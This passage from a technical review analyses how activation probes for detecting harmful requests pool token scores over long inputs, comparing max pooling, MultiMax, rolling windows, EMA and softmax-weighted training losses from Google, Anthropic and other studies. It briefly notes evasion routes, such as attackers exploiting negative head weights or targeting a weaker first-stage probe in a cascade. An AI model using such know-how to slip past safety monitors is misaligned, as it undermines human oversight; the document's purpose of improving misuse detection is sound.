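Max pooling does better on somewhat longer text. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors of hallucinations (false statements by a language model) on answers of up to 256 or 1,024 tokens. Max pooling had the highest average score in all six conditions. On one model, Mistral-Nemo, its lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 points at the 256-token limit to 12.1 at the 1,024-token limit. Dilution would produce this pattern, but 1,024 tokens is far too short to show what happens to false alarms at a million.

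Taking the maximum also discards information about how much of the text is relevant. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) built ten-sentence paragraphs containing between zero and ten sentences about a topic such as corporate governance. In five of six comparisons, the mean-pooled score tracked the number of relevant sentences more closely than the max-pooled score. They took the maximum of each activation dimension across tokens before scoring, which differs slightly from taking the highest token score. The lost information may not matter for misuse detection, because one harmful request is enough to justify flagging the text.

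### MultiMax

Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax for long inputs. It replaces the single maximum with several, one for each head:

1. Pass each token's activation xⱼ through a small neural network to get a shorter list of numbers, yⱼ. The same network serves every token and every head.
2. For each head h, compute the token's score vₕ · yⱼ, where vₕ is that head's learned list of weights.
3. For each head, keep the highest score found anywhere in the input.
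4. Add up these maxima.

With H heads, the pooled score is

Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Kramár and colleagues take the activations from the layer halfway through Gemini. They use ten heads by default and also test twenty. An extra head adds little computation, because most of the network's computation happens before the heads. The probe also needs little memory, since it can process tokens one at a time and store only the highest score so far for each head.

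MultiMax takes each head's maximum across tokens before adding them, and this order affects the score. Suppose one token scores 5 on the first head and 0 on the second, while another scores 0 and 5. MultiMax gives the input a score of 10. If the probe instead added the heads' scores at each token and then took the maximum, the input would score 5. Having several heads would then add nothing, because a single head with their summed weights would produce the same output.

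MultiMax adds the maximum scores from its heads, so it can combine different kinds of evidence from different places. One head might respond to a mention of malware and another to a request to avoid detection, though training determines what each head responds to. The drawback is that the two tokens may be unrelated. In a large code repository, one head's maximum can come from a comment in the first file and another's from a test script 900,000 tokens later, and MultiMax adds them as if they came from the same sentence.

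Extra heads can also make the false-alarm problem worse. Suppose each head's benign scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens raises each head's average maximum by 1.62, so the sum of the maximums rises by 16.2 with ten heads and 32.4 with twenty. The sum's standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of heads. The rise is therefore 4.6 times the sum's standard deviation at 1,000 tokens with one head, about 15 times with ten and 21 times with twenty.

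A threshold chosen on short inputs would be too low in all of these cases, but the error is largest with twenty heads. This fits the results from Gemini, where a ten-head MultiMax probe flagged 8% of long benign prompts and a twenty-head version flagged 82%, with thresholds chosen on short data. MultiMax results also varied widely between training runs, so the number of heads may not explain the whole difference.

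In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the standard attention probe missed most long attacks and flagged none of the long benign prompts. They introduce MultiMax to stop attention probes from "overtriggering" on long contexts, but these results point to the opposite fault. Their other explanation, that a hard maximum prevents dilution, fits the data better.

### Two probes found by AlphaEvolve

Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. The system tests each version and uses the best as examples for further rewrites. The search started from a simple attention probe and evaluated about 2,500 designs. The team estimates that the search closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible performance.

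They selected two designs for further testing. The first, from early in the search, is MultiMax with a learned weight for each head:

Σₕ wₕ · maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

AlphaEvolve started from a program that used softmax weights and arrived at the maxima by itself. The learned weights let the probe rely more on some heads than on others.

The second, more complicated design came from the end of the search. It normalises each activation, passes it through a small network and computes a set of features for each token. It multiplies each feature by a gate, a positive number that the probe also computes from the token, so the gate can shrink a strong feature value. For each feature, the probe records the highest value in the input and the lowest value with its sign reversed. The final score is a weighted sum of these numbers.

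Recording a feature's highest and lowest values lets it contribute evidence in either direction. The maximum alone would miss strongly negative values, even informative ones. During training, one penalty pushes unneeded weights toward zero and another reduces duplication among features.

Both designs keep the guarantee against dilution only if their final weights are all positive, which the published descriptions don't require. If a head has a negative weight, benign text that raises its maximum lowers the harm score. An attacker could in principle exploit this in the way *More Is Never Less* describes for malware. Both probes missed more long attacks than the ten-head MultiMax probe, but they also raised fewer false alarms, so higher thresholds could explain the extra misses.

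Kramár and colleagues attribute much of a large early improvement during the search to lucky training runs, and the final designs beat the original attention probe by less than expected from their search scores. Late programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", which the team thinks came from an instruction to the language model to make crazy suggestions.

The long-context results of these two probes need a further caveat because the design search used some long-context data for validation. Kramár and colleagues disclose this in an appendix, although they describe the probes as trained only on short inputs. The search ranked designs by their worst weighted error, with a 1% FPR on ordinary short prompts counting as much as a 5% FPR on long benign prompts, or as missing half the attacks, short or long. In the main text, they write that the search excluded false alarms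 on long prompts. This conflicts with the appendix, which is more specific.

If the appendix is right, the probes were trained on short data, but long data helped to select their designs. Success on long prompts is then weaker evidence that a design generalises by itself. Kramár and colleagues retrained both designs on their final training data. They doubt that the contamination was significant, because the designs also did well with a different model on unrelated datasets. But the ordinary attention probe did about equally well on those datasets and still failed on long prompts, so doing well on them is little evidence that a design works on long contexts.

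### When one alarming term decides the score

He et al. object that both hard maxima and softmax weighting let a few high-scoring tokens determine the result. In one example, a novelist asks for names for fictional diseases and wonders whether "Neo-Ebola" is too close to the real virus. An earlier Anthropic probe, which gave the most weight to its highest-scoring windows, wrongly flagged the request. A maximum over single tokens has the same weakness, because low scores elsewhere in the prompt can't offset a high score on the name.

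To test this more systematically, He and colleagues combined 64 biological terms with 12 harmless settings, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and translations. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how suspicious each was, and kept the 448 prompts with the lowest rating. All the probes did worse on these than on the other biology tests. So did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, which suggests pooling isn't the only cause.

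Their remedy is to require high scores from several pieces of text, by averaging the highest-scoring windows. The worked example shows why this can help. At a threshold of 3, a million-token benign input has a 25% chance of containing at least one token above the threshold, but only a 0.3% chance of containing at least three. About 42 of the 50 harmful tokens score above the threshold, so requiring three instead of one would miss almost no additional attacks.

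Those figures assume independent errors. A name like "Neo-Ebola" can take up several tokens and appear repeatedly in a conversation, so three high scores may all come from the same mistake. On the keyword test, He and colleagues' method beat the earlier Anthropic probe by 1.5 AUROC points on one model and 2.7 on another, and ranked second among the methods on both.

It still failed, as did most of the other probes, on players' requests for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. He and colleagues also report worse performance on long professional conversations full of technical terms. Many separate passages in such a conversation can have high scores, so requiring agreement doesn't rule out a false alarm.

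## Scoring windows of tokens and choosing their width

Rolling-window pooling averages the scores inside each short run of consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. For a window of w tokens, the pooled score is

maxᵢ (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + s₍ᵢ₊w₋₁₎) / w

McKenzie and colleagues brought the rule to activation probes and called it "max of rolling means". Kramár and colleagues note that text classifiers had taken maxima over short windows for years before that. A window of one token gives max pooling, and a window as long as the input gives mean pooling. At widths in between, averaging smooths out isolated wrong scores, and text outside the window can't dilute a short harmful span.

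### What averaging ten tokens does

Independent errors partly cancel in an average, so the average of w scores has a standard deviation 1/√w times that of a single score. In the worked example, averaging over a window of ten tokens reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.32. Benign scores have a mean of −2, so a benign window reaches a threshold of 0 only if its average is more than six standard deviations above that mean. About 0.01% of benign million-token inputs contain such a window. Max pooling with the same threshold would flag all benign inputs of that length, because about 2% of single benign tokens score above 0.

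The 50-token harmful span still scores about +4, because windows fit entirely inside it. A much shorter span scores lower, because any window that covers it also includes benign tokens. A window with three harmful tokens and seven benign ones averages (3·4 − 7·2)/10 = −0.2, so without noise the rule misses a three-token span. A fourth harmful token raises the average to +0.4, and the rule catches the span. With noise, the highest of the eight windows containing all three tokens of the shorter span averages above 0 about half the time. For a four-token span, the chance is about 98%.

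Averaging helps even more when extreme scores are common. With the Laplace distribution from the previous section, ten-token windows lower the threshold that gives a 1% FPR at a million tokens from 10.5 to about 0.2, and the rule catches the 50-token span almost every time. *Scan statistic tail probability assessment based on process covariance and window size* (2013) cites the same advantage in other fields, where taking a maximum over sums instead of single values improves both detection and tolerance of measurement error.

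The 0.01% figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the errors of adjacent tokens have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further token of distance, the standard deviation of a ten-token average rises from 0.32 to 0.51. Nearly every benign million-token input then contains a window above 0. Raising the threshold to about +0.9 brings the FPR back to 1% and still catches the 50-token span, but a developer who assumed independence would have set the threshold far too low.

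Averaging also doesn't help with benign passages whose scores really are high. In the 1,000-token security tutorial from the previous section, token scores average 0, so about half of its windows exceed a threshold of 0. A threshold of +2 would avoid flagging the tutorial, but a ten-token window would then need about seven harmful tokens to exceed it.

### Matching the window to the span

Suppose each harmful token scores δ higher than a benign one, and the harmful span is k tokens long. A window of w tokens that fits inside the span has an average score δ above the benign level. Measured in standard deviations of the window's noise, this rise is δ·√w, which grows with the width. Once the window is wider than the span, it also includes benign tokens, and the rise becomes δ·k/√w, which shrinks with the width. The rise is therefore greatest when w = k.

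A window four times too wide or too narrow halves the rise. The 50-token span raises the score by 6 standard deviations with single tokens, 19 with a window of 10, 42 with a window of 50 and 9.5 with a window of 1,000. The threshold for a 1% FPR at a million tokens stays at roughly 5 to 5.6 standard deviations across these widths. The example's strong signal therefore stays above the threshold with almost any reasonable window, and the width matters mostly for spans that are shorter or less obviously harmful.

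Statisticians have studied the same problem using scan statistics, which are used to find an unusual stretch in a long sequence. In *Online change-point detection for a transient change*, Noonan (2021) compared tests for a temporary rise in the mean of normally distributed values, with thresholds that gave one false alarm per 500 values on average. Noonan tried windows of 5 to 20 values for a rise lasting 10 values, and windows of 10 to 40 for a rise lasting 20. In both cases, the test was most likely to detect the rise when the window was as long as the rise.

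*Quantitative phenotype scan statistic* (QPSS) reports a similar result from a genetics simulation. The method looks for clusters of disease-related variants along the genome, and detection could drop considerably when the window was too large relative to the cluster. A window that is too small reduces detection less, because several windows then fit inside the cluster and each is another chance to detect it.

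A harm probe's developer doesn't know how long the next attack will be, but can scan with several window widths at once. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (Walther, 2021) reviews how to do this without causing many more false alarms. The method measures each window's rise above the benign average in standard deviations, so that windows of different widths are comparable, then sets a lower threshold for wider windows.

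Wide windows can have a lower threshold because an input of n tokens contains only about n/w non-overlapping windows of width w. The highest benign window score is therefore near √(2 ln(n/w)) standard deviations above average. At a million tokens, this is 5.3 for single tokens and 3.7 for windows of 1,000. A single threshold for all widths would have to be high enough for the narrow windows, which is higher than the wide ones need. Walther notes that with separate thresholds, the scan detects long spans much better and short ones only slightly worse.

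The formula isn't accurate enough to use directly, because it favors wide windows too much with realistic amounts of data. One alternative Walther describes groups widths within a factor of two of each other into blocks and gives each block its own threshold, found by simulation. Widths up to 1,024 then need only about ten thresholds. This method doesn't require normally distributed scores, so a developer could estimate the thresholds from benign text rather than by simulation. It also takes little computation, because moving a window of any width by one token only requires adding the newest score and subtracting the oldest.

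McKenzie et al. and Kramár et al. each use a single window width. Scanning several widths would be most useful if attacks range from one sentence to several pages. In Noonan's comparison, a test that scanned a range of widths did better than a single window unless that window was close to the right length. However, this particular test also required the size of the rise to be known in advance.

According to the theory Walther reviews, no test can reliably detect a span of w values among n if its average is less than about √(2 ln(n/w)/w) standard deviations above the background. For 50 tokens in a million, the threshold is 0.63 standard deviations, about a tenth of the gap in the worked example. Harm spread thinly over distant passages may leave no single window suspicious, whatever the width.

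### The exponential moving average

An exponential moving average (EMA) gets a similar effect without a fixed window. After each token, the probe updates a running average:

Eⱼ = a·sⱼ + (1 − a)·Eⱼ₋₁

The rate a is between 0 and 1. The newest token has weight a, the one before it a·(1 − a), the one before that a·(1 − a)², and so on. With a = 0.5, the weight halves with each step back, so a token ten places before the newest has less than a thousandth of the total weight. The pooled score is the highest value the running average reaches anywhere in the input.

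To compare an EMA with a window, we can ask which width removes the same amount of noise. If token scores are independent with a variance of 1, the variance of the EMA is the sum of its squared weights:

a² · (1 + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)⁴ + …) = a / (2 − a)

Averaging w independent token scores divides their variance by w. An exponential moving average that gives the newest score a weight of a multiplies the variance by a/(2 − a), so it is equivalent to a window of (2 − a)/a tokens. This is 3 tokens for a = 0.5 and 19 for a = 0.1. Matching a window of w tokens requires a = 2/(w + 1), or about 0.12 for a window of 16.

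An EMA with a = 0.5 is therefore much closer to max pooling than to a ten-token window. In the worked example, keeping the FPR at 1% on million-token inputs requires a threshold of about +1.2 for the EMA, −0.24 for the ten-token window, and 3.61 for max pooling. The EMA also reacts quickly, since two harmful tokens in a row raise it from −2 to +2.5 on average.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average over a window while training their probe but switch to an EMA when running it, because an EMA stores only one number between tokens, while a 16-token window needs the last 16 scores. They describe the switch as a computational convenience, though storing 16 numbers takes little memory.

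The EMA's starting value can cause false positives. Kramár and colleagues define the EMA on raw token scores and start it at 0. In the worked example, where benign scores average −2, a rate of 0.1 makes the EMA about −0.2 after the first token, and it takes dozens of tokens to settle near −2. The highest value in a benign input is therefore usually near the start, because of the initial 0. Once the EMA has settled, a threshold of about −0.7 would give an FPR of 1%, but that threshold would flag almost every input at its first token. Starting the EMA at the typical benign score would fix this.

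Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by converting each token score to a probability before averaging, so an EMA that starts at 0 starts at "certainly harmless". The conversion also limits how far one wrong score can move the EMA. With a = 0.5, a single token with a probability near 1 lifts the EMA from 0.12, the benign level in the worked example, to about 0.56, however extreme its raw score was. It takes four such tokens in a row to pass 0.9. If the probe averaged raw scores, one benign token with a score of +10 would lift the EMA to +4, as high as a long harmful span would.

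### Google's rolling attention probe

Kramár and colleagues combine windows with attention pooling. Their "max of rolling means attention probe" has ten heads and a window of ten tokens by default. For the window that ends at token t, a head computes

Σⱼ e^(aⱼ)·sⱼ / Σⱼ e^(aⱼ)

where aⱼ is the token's query score and both sums run over only the ten tokens in the window. The head's output is the highest value over all windows. Kramár and colleagues write the formula for one head, and their multi-head designs generally add up the heads' outputs.

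They define the weights with a softmax over the whole input and then divide by the sum of the weights inside the window. All the softmax weights have the same denominator, so it cancels, and tokens outside the window have no effect on the result. If k of the w tokens in a window are harmful and their query scores exceed the others' by d, their share of the weight is

k·e^d / (k·e^d + w − k)

This is the formula for ordinary attention pooling with the window's width w in place of the input's length n, so adding benign text can't dilute an existing window. With d = 6, a single harmful token in a window of ten gets 98% of the weight and gives the window a score of +3.9. With ordinary attention over a million tokens, the entire 50-token harmful span gets 2% of the weight.

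But the more the weights favor one token, the less noise the window averages away. Suppose a benign token has a wrong score of +10 and a query score 6 above its neighbours'. The attention-weighted window then scores +9.7, whereas a plain average of the same ten tokens gives −0.8. The probe behaves like a rolling average when the query scores inside the window are nearly equal, and more like a maximum when they differ widely. Training may produce a query vector that gives misleading words little weight, as in the "jammer" example, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

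Even with windowing, longer inputs produce more false alarms, so the threshold still has to suit the input length, as it does for MultiMax.

Windows seem to lose little accuracy on short text. Kramár and colleagues tested their probe designs on Gemma 2 9B activations, using public classification datasets on topics such as ethics, news and truthfulness. The rolling probe had a median AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.983 for an ordinary attention probe with the same number of heads. The gap was wider on a dataset of commonsense moral judgements, at 0.91 against 0.94. McKenzie and colleagues found that windows do worse when the label depends on the whole text, and the wider gap fits that finding, though one dataset is weak evidence.

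### The widths that developers chose

Published probes use windows of 10, 16 and 40 tokens, or roughly 8, 12 and 30 English words. The last two columns of the table apply plain averages of each width to the worked example, with inputs of a million tokens and an FPR of 1%:

| Source | Width in tokens | Reason given | Threshold | Harmful tokens needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | 10 | None, a default setting | −0.24 | 3 |
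| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | 16 | One stray score shouldn't flag a whole exchange | −0.62 | 4 |
| McKenzie and colleagues | 40 | Tuned over a grid of settings | −1.14 | 6 |

The wider windows need a few more harmful tokens, but they can detect milder harm. A long passage whose scores average −1 would usually stay below the thresholds for 10 and 16 tokens but exceed the one for 40. This advantage depends on all benign text averaging −2. In practice, a threshold of −1.14 would flag any security manual whose scores are even slightly raised, so a developer would have to set it higher and lose much of the benefit.

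None of the reasons given for choosing a window width is based on the length of a harmful request. The reason Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give supports averaging over neighbouring tokens in general, and would apply equally well to 12 or 30 tokens. McKenzie and colleagues tuned on short texts. A 40-token window covered a large part of a typical training example, so the rule was already close to mean pooling. A width that works well on such texts may not be the best for finding a request in a code repository.

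If a typical harmful request is a sentence of 20 words, or about 27 tokens, all three widths are within a factor of three of its length. By the square-root rule, a ten-token window gets about 60% of the best possible rise above the noise, and a 40-token window gets about 80%. Either would be enough with a signal as strong as in the worked example. For real probes, the choice also depends on how many tokens apart errors stay correlated, because a window has to be wider than that to average away much of the noise.

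### Anthropic's comparison of mean, EMA and suffix probes

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced the EMA probe in 2025 because they expected a mean-pooled probe to miss dangerous content in long inputs. Their study covers prompts that seek help with biological weapons, and it applies the probes only to the prompt, not the model's answer.

The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. Claude 3.5 models wrote them from a "constitution", a document that sets out which content is allowed and which is restricted. The team then disguised many of the prompts, for example by translating them, putting them into cipher or wrapping them in jailbreak templates. They compared three linear probes:

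- The mean probe uses mean pooling in both training and testing.
- The EMA probe is trained in exactly the same way. At test time, it scores every token, converts the scores to probabilities and takes the highest value of an EMA with a = 0.5, the rate that did best in preliminary experiments.
- The suffix probe adds a question after the prompt, asking whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, and scores only the last token.

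For comparison, the team trained separate language models as classifiers. The four smaller ones (XS, S, M and L) need about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the largest, XL.

About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions, disguised in ways that were partly new to the classifiers. The other 2,500 came from people hired to attack an earlier safety system, and had succeeded in getting a harmful answer from the model. The harmless prompts included many borderline cases, so the team expected higher false positive rates than on ordinary traffic.

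An ordinary AUROC is a poor measure of performance at the low false positive rates (FPRs) that matter in deployment, because rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of its horizontal axis. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore put the FPR on a logarithmic scale and measured the area under the curve between 0.1% and 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

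By this measure, the mean probe did worse than even the smallest classifier, XS. The EMA and suffix probes did about equally well, and both ranked between the next two sizes, S and M. The EMA probe doesn't need the extra computation that the suffix probe's added question requires.

The gap between the mean and EMA probes is unusually direct evidence about pooling, because both learn their weights from averaged activations and so the gap comes from how they combine tokens at test time. It can't all be attributed to dilution, since the EMA probe also converts scores to probabilities before averaging. The results aren't split by prompt length, so they don't show whether the EMA probe's advantage grows with longer prompts, as the dilution argument predicts. The EMA probe's equivalent window is only three tokens, so it could also raise many more false alarms on inputs much longer than those in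 the test set.

The team also used each detector as the first stage of a cascade, in which it passes the more suspicious prompts to the XL classifier and treats the rest as harmless. The cost of such a system is

cost of first stage + f · cost of XL

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If the EMA probe, at its assumed cost of 0.1%, passed on 5% of them, the total would be 5.1% of the cost of running XL on everything. With either the EMA probe or a copy of the main model with one retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. For budgets below 5% of XL's cost, the EMA probe was the best first stage.

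Some cascades did slightly better than XL alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first stage removes more of XL's false alarms than of its correct detections. They warn that this may not hold against someone who targets the system, since a prompt that the weaker first stage misses never reaches XL. The prompts they used came from attackers who were targeting other Claude models and knew nothing about the probes.

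## Training the probe for the pooling rule it will use

Developers commonly train a probe either with the pooling rule it will use in deployment or with a different one. Kramár and colleagues switch rules when they train some probes with attention and then run them with maxima, and Anthropic's 2025 EMA probe also switched, having learned its weights from plain averages. Switching can make training easier, because the rules that best resist dilution can be harder to train with. But each rule corrects different errors in the token scores, so a probe that does well under its training rule can do badly under another.

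### How each rule spreads the updates

Training changes the probe's weights in small steps that reduce a loss. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a harmful input and −ln(1 − p) for a benign one, where p is the probe's probability of harm. For a linear probe, each step moves the weights w in the direction

(y − p) · Σⱼ cⱼ·xⱼ

Here y is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a benign one, xⱼ is the activation of token j, and cⱼ is how much the pooled score rises when that token's score rises by one. A harmful input moves the weights toward its activations, and a benign input moves them away. The pooling rule sets cⱼ, which determines how much each token affects the weight update.

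The last two columns of the table apply this to a 1,000-token input with the 50-token harmful span from the worked example. The first of them assumes a probe with random weights, and the second a trained probe with the example's scores and a d of 6:

| Pooling rule | cⱼ | Span's share of the update, untrained | Span's share, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/n for every token | 5% | 5% |
| Attention | The token's attention weight | About 5% | 95.5% |
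| Ten-token window | 1/10 in the highest window, 0 elsewhere | 5% on average | Nearly 100% |
| Max | 1 for the highest token, 0 elsewhere | 5% on average | Nearly 100% |

With mean pooling, 95% of the update from a harmful input raises the scores of benign tokens. Most of this cancels out, because benign inputs contain similar tokens and their updates lower those scores again. If the weights start at zero and the two classes are equally large, the first step moves w along the difference between the classes' average activations. When the surrounding text is similar in both classes, that difference points from benign tokens toward harmful ones, so a probe trained on averages can still produce useful token scores. But the difference also includes anything else that varies on average between the classes, so if the harmful examples happen to be more polite, the probe learns to treat politeness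 as evidence of harm.

Max pooling sends the whole update to the highest-scoring token. Before the probe has learned anything, that token lies outside the harmful span of the harmful input 95% of the time, in which case the update raises the score of a harmless token. Updates from benign inputs can correct this later, but which tokens score highest early on depends on the random starting weights. This may partly explain why MultiMax results vary so much between training runs. On benign inputs, updating only the highest-scoring token is useful because it always corrects the worst false alarm.

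*Max-pooling Network Revisited* mathematically compares gradient sizes under max and mean pooling. If only s of an input's T tokens carry a feature and the others contribute nothing, the squared size of the gradient is larger under max pooling by a factor on the order of (T/s)², or 400 when 50 of 1,000 tokens carry the feature. The paper notes that this doesn't prove faster training when many examples share one model. The Adam optimiser used in the paper also rescales each step, so a gradient that is only smaller harms training less than one that points in the wrong direction.

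Leaving out tokens that can't carry evidence is a simple way to help a mean-pooled probe. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, formatting markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example for high-stakes detection, and they were the same in both classes. Removing them roughly doubled the share of the average that came from words.

### Switching the rule after training

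Training a probe on average token scores does little to suppress isolated high scores, because they barely change the average or the loss. If the developer then switches to max pooling, one such score can determine whether the input is flagged. The developer also has to choose a new threshold, because the highest score in an input is well above the average.

Switching between similar rules is safer. On their public datasets, Kramár and colleagues used MultiMax to run probes that had been trained with ten-token attention windows. The median AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.976 with ten heads and from 0.978 to 0.970 with twenty. These texts are short, so the results don't show what happens when a benign input has a million tokens, any of which could get a stray high score. On the near-million-token prompts, one probe did well after a switch, but others raised far more false alarms.

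*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) makes a more drastic switch between training and use with a detector called SIREN. During training, SIREN averages selected activations over the whole text and passes the average to a small neural network. The same network then scores individual tokens without further training. The paper justifies this by describing the classifier as working on an average of token-level signals. That would be exactly right for a linear probe, but a neural network's score for an average can differ from the average of its scores. Single activations also vary much more than the averages the network trained on. The paper's illustration of the safest and most harmful tokens is weak evidence that the token scores are accurate enough to pool.

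### Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss

A probe that monitors an answer as the model writes it needs a good score at every position, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. If every token gets its exchange's label, the probe learns to rate a harmless opening that appears equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges as 50% likely to be harmful.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues change the training in two ways. They first average the token scores over the latest 16 tokens:

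z̄ₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) / 16

They then calculate the loss at every position and give the most weight to positions with the highest averages:

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σᵤ e^(z̄ᵤ/τ)

loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, and τ is a temperature, which they set to 1. A very low τ would put all the weight on the highest window, and a very high one would weight all windows equally.

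Suppose the harmful exchange in the worked example opens with 950 harmless tokens, followed by the 50 harmful ones. A score of −2 in the opening gives a loss of 2.1, because the exchange is labeled "harmful". With equal weights, the opening adds about 2.0 to the total loss, so training pushes its scores up. With softmax weights, the opening has only 4.5% of the weight and adds less than 0.1. A harmless exchange with the same opening has no high-scoring windows to reduce the opening's weight, so the opening counts fully and training pushes its scores down.

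The same weighting penalises false alarms. If one window in a benign 1,000-token exchange scores +4 and the rest score −2, that window gets 29% of the weight and adds 1.2 to the loss, compared with 0.004 under equal weights. The heavy penalty makes sense when a single flag is enough to stop the model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that weighting by the absolute value of the score would fail because it would penalise confident "harmless" scores early in a harmful exchange.

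McKenzie and colleagues' softmax-weighted probe uses similar weights to average the scores into one overall score and calculates a single loss from it, whereas Anthropic's method calculates a loss at every position and takes a weighted average of the losses.

To test the two changes, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 with both, one or neither. They measured how many attacks succeeded in about 7,000 exchanges that human testers had written to obtain CBRN information, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Averaging or weighting alone reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it further. Of the window sizes they tried, about 16 tokens worked best, and much narrower or wider windows did worse.

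They also compared the method with a "cumulative maximum" loss, which uses the highest probability so far as the prediction at each position. This loss resembles a system that stops at the first flag, but each prediction's gradient passes through only one position, which can make training difficult. A variant starts with the ordinary probabilities and gradually shifts to the cumulative maximum. The softmax-weighted loss with averaging beat both.

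These tests cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, and the loss works less well on longer inputs. Its weights follow the same formula as attention pooling, so with a six-point gap the 50-token span would hold 17% of the weight at 100,000 tokens and 2% at a million. Training on inputs this long would mostly raise the scores of harmless text. Halving τ to 0.5 would raise the span's share to 89% at a million tokens, but it would also concentrate the updates on fewer windows early in training.

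Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) objects that early in training, the weights depend on scores the probe hasn't yet learned to assign properly. A token that scores high by chance gets a large weight, which can amplify noise. SingProbe instead weights each token in proportion to e^(β·pₜ/T), where pₜ is its probability of harm and T is a temperature. β starts near 0 while the probabilities are similar, which gives a plain average, and rises toward 1 as they spread out.

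How serious the original problem is depends on the probe's starting weights. If they are small, every window starts with a score near zero and the softmax weights are already almost equal. SingProbe's method also limits how much a token can count, because probabilities differ by at most 1. With T = 1, no token can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another, so the 50 harmful tokens in a 1,000-token response would get at most an eighth of the total weight. The method needs a much smaller T to protect a long harmless opening.

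### Averaging the highest windows

He and colleagues keep the 16-token averages but replace the softmax weights. They take the K highest windows, average their scores, and calculate one loss for the whole exchange:

S = (1/K) · Σ z̄ₜ over the K highest windows

They use K = 8, so a benign exchange has a low loss only if its eight highest-scoring windows have a low average score.

They add a penalty on the variance of window scores, which they call segment variance regularisation. Each window gets a weight pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ/2), so higher-scoring windows count more, and the penalty is

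Σₜ pₜ·(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σₜ pₜ

where μ is the average window score under the same weights. They multiply the penalty by 0.01 and apply it only to benign exchanges. A harmful exchange can legitimately have high scores in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up, so smoothing them out would remove real evidence. In the chemical-weapons tests, applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well lowered performance on all three models.

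The two parts don't work quite as He and colleagues describe them. They say that several windows must jointly support a harmful verdict, but the formula allows the windows to overlap. Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens. A single token with an extreme score raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it, so it can raise the average of the top eight as much as it raises the highest window score. Requiring the windows to start at least 16 tokens apart would solve this. The variance penalty is supposed to encourage consistency among neighbouring windows, but it ignores their positions, so shuffling the windows would not change it.

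The method still did better than Anthropic's earlier loss. The table gives log-scale AUROC, which emphasises false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, as percentages:

| Tests and model | Softmax-weighted loss | Top 8 windows | Top 8 with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| Biological, Qwen3 8B | 60.9 | 77.7 | 80.5 |
| Biological, Gemma 2 9B | 70.5 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
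| Chemical, Llama 3.1 8B | 78.9 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| Chemical, Qwen3 8B | 73.5 | 75.5 | 76.2 |
| Chemical, Gemma 2 9B | 76.4 | 77.6 | 78.1 |

The other baselines were mean, softmax-weighted and attention pooling, Google's rolling attention probe, and language models fine-tuned as classifiers. On the biological tests with Llama, the new probe scored 82.2, about the same as the fine-tuned classifier's 82.4. It did better than the classifier on the chemical tests, at 76.3 against 66.4, and worse on the general high-stakes texts.

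Most of the gain on the biological tests comes from a private set of conversations about biology. The biological score is the average of that set and a set of jailbreaks mixed with ordinary chats. On Gemma, the new method raised the jailbreak score by only 1 point, from 94.2 to 95.2, so the score on the private set must have risen by about 27 points. The chemical gains are much smaller, and on Llama the two-point gain from averaging the top eight windows is less than the variation between training runs. Chemical scores improved more, by 7 to 12 points, when the probe read the output of the model's feed-forward networks instead of the residual stream, the running total that layers add to.

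He and colleagues report in the abstract that the method improves the detection rate at a 1% FPR "by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines". This could mean a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, and the paper gives no exact detection rates to settle it. However, the introduction pairs the 35.55% with a 16.80% increase in log-scale AUROC, which is exactly the difference between 82.15 and 65.35 for Llama on the biological tests. The relative increase would be 25.7%. The 35.55% is therefore probably also in percentage points, from the same comparison with Anthropic's loss. If so, the probe trained with that loss missed at least 35.55% of the harmful exchanges at that FPR.

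He and colleagues also change the pooling rule after training, smoothing the scores with an EMA instead of averaging the eight highest windows. They tried rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and performance fell steadily as the rate rose, both for their probe and for Anthropic's. They attribute this to low rates covering a longer stretch of text. Low rates may also help by matching training more closely, since a rate of 0.12 removes as much noise as a 16-token window. Testing rates below 0.1 would help distinguish these explanations, because results should keep improving if the reason is the added context, but not if it is the closer match with training.

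The experiments are good evidence that the training objective works better on ordinary conversations. But the CBRN exchanges averaged only about 3,000 tokens, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work on million-token prompts, which have more than 300 times as many windows.

### Transforming each token before pooling

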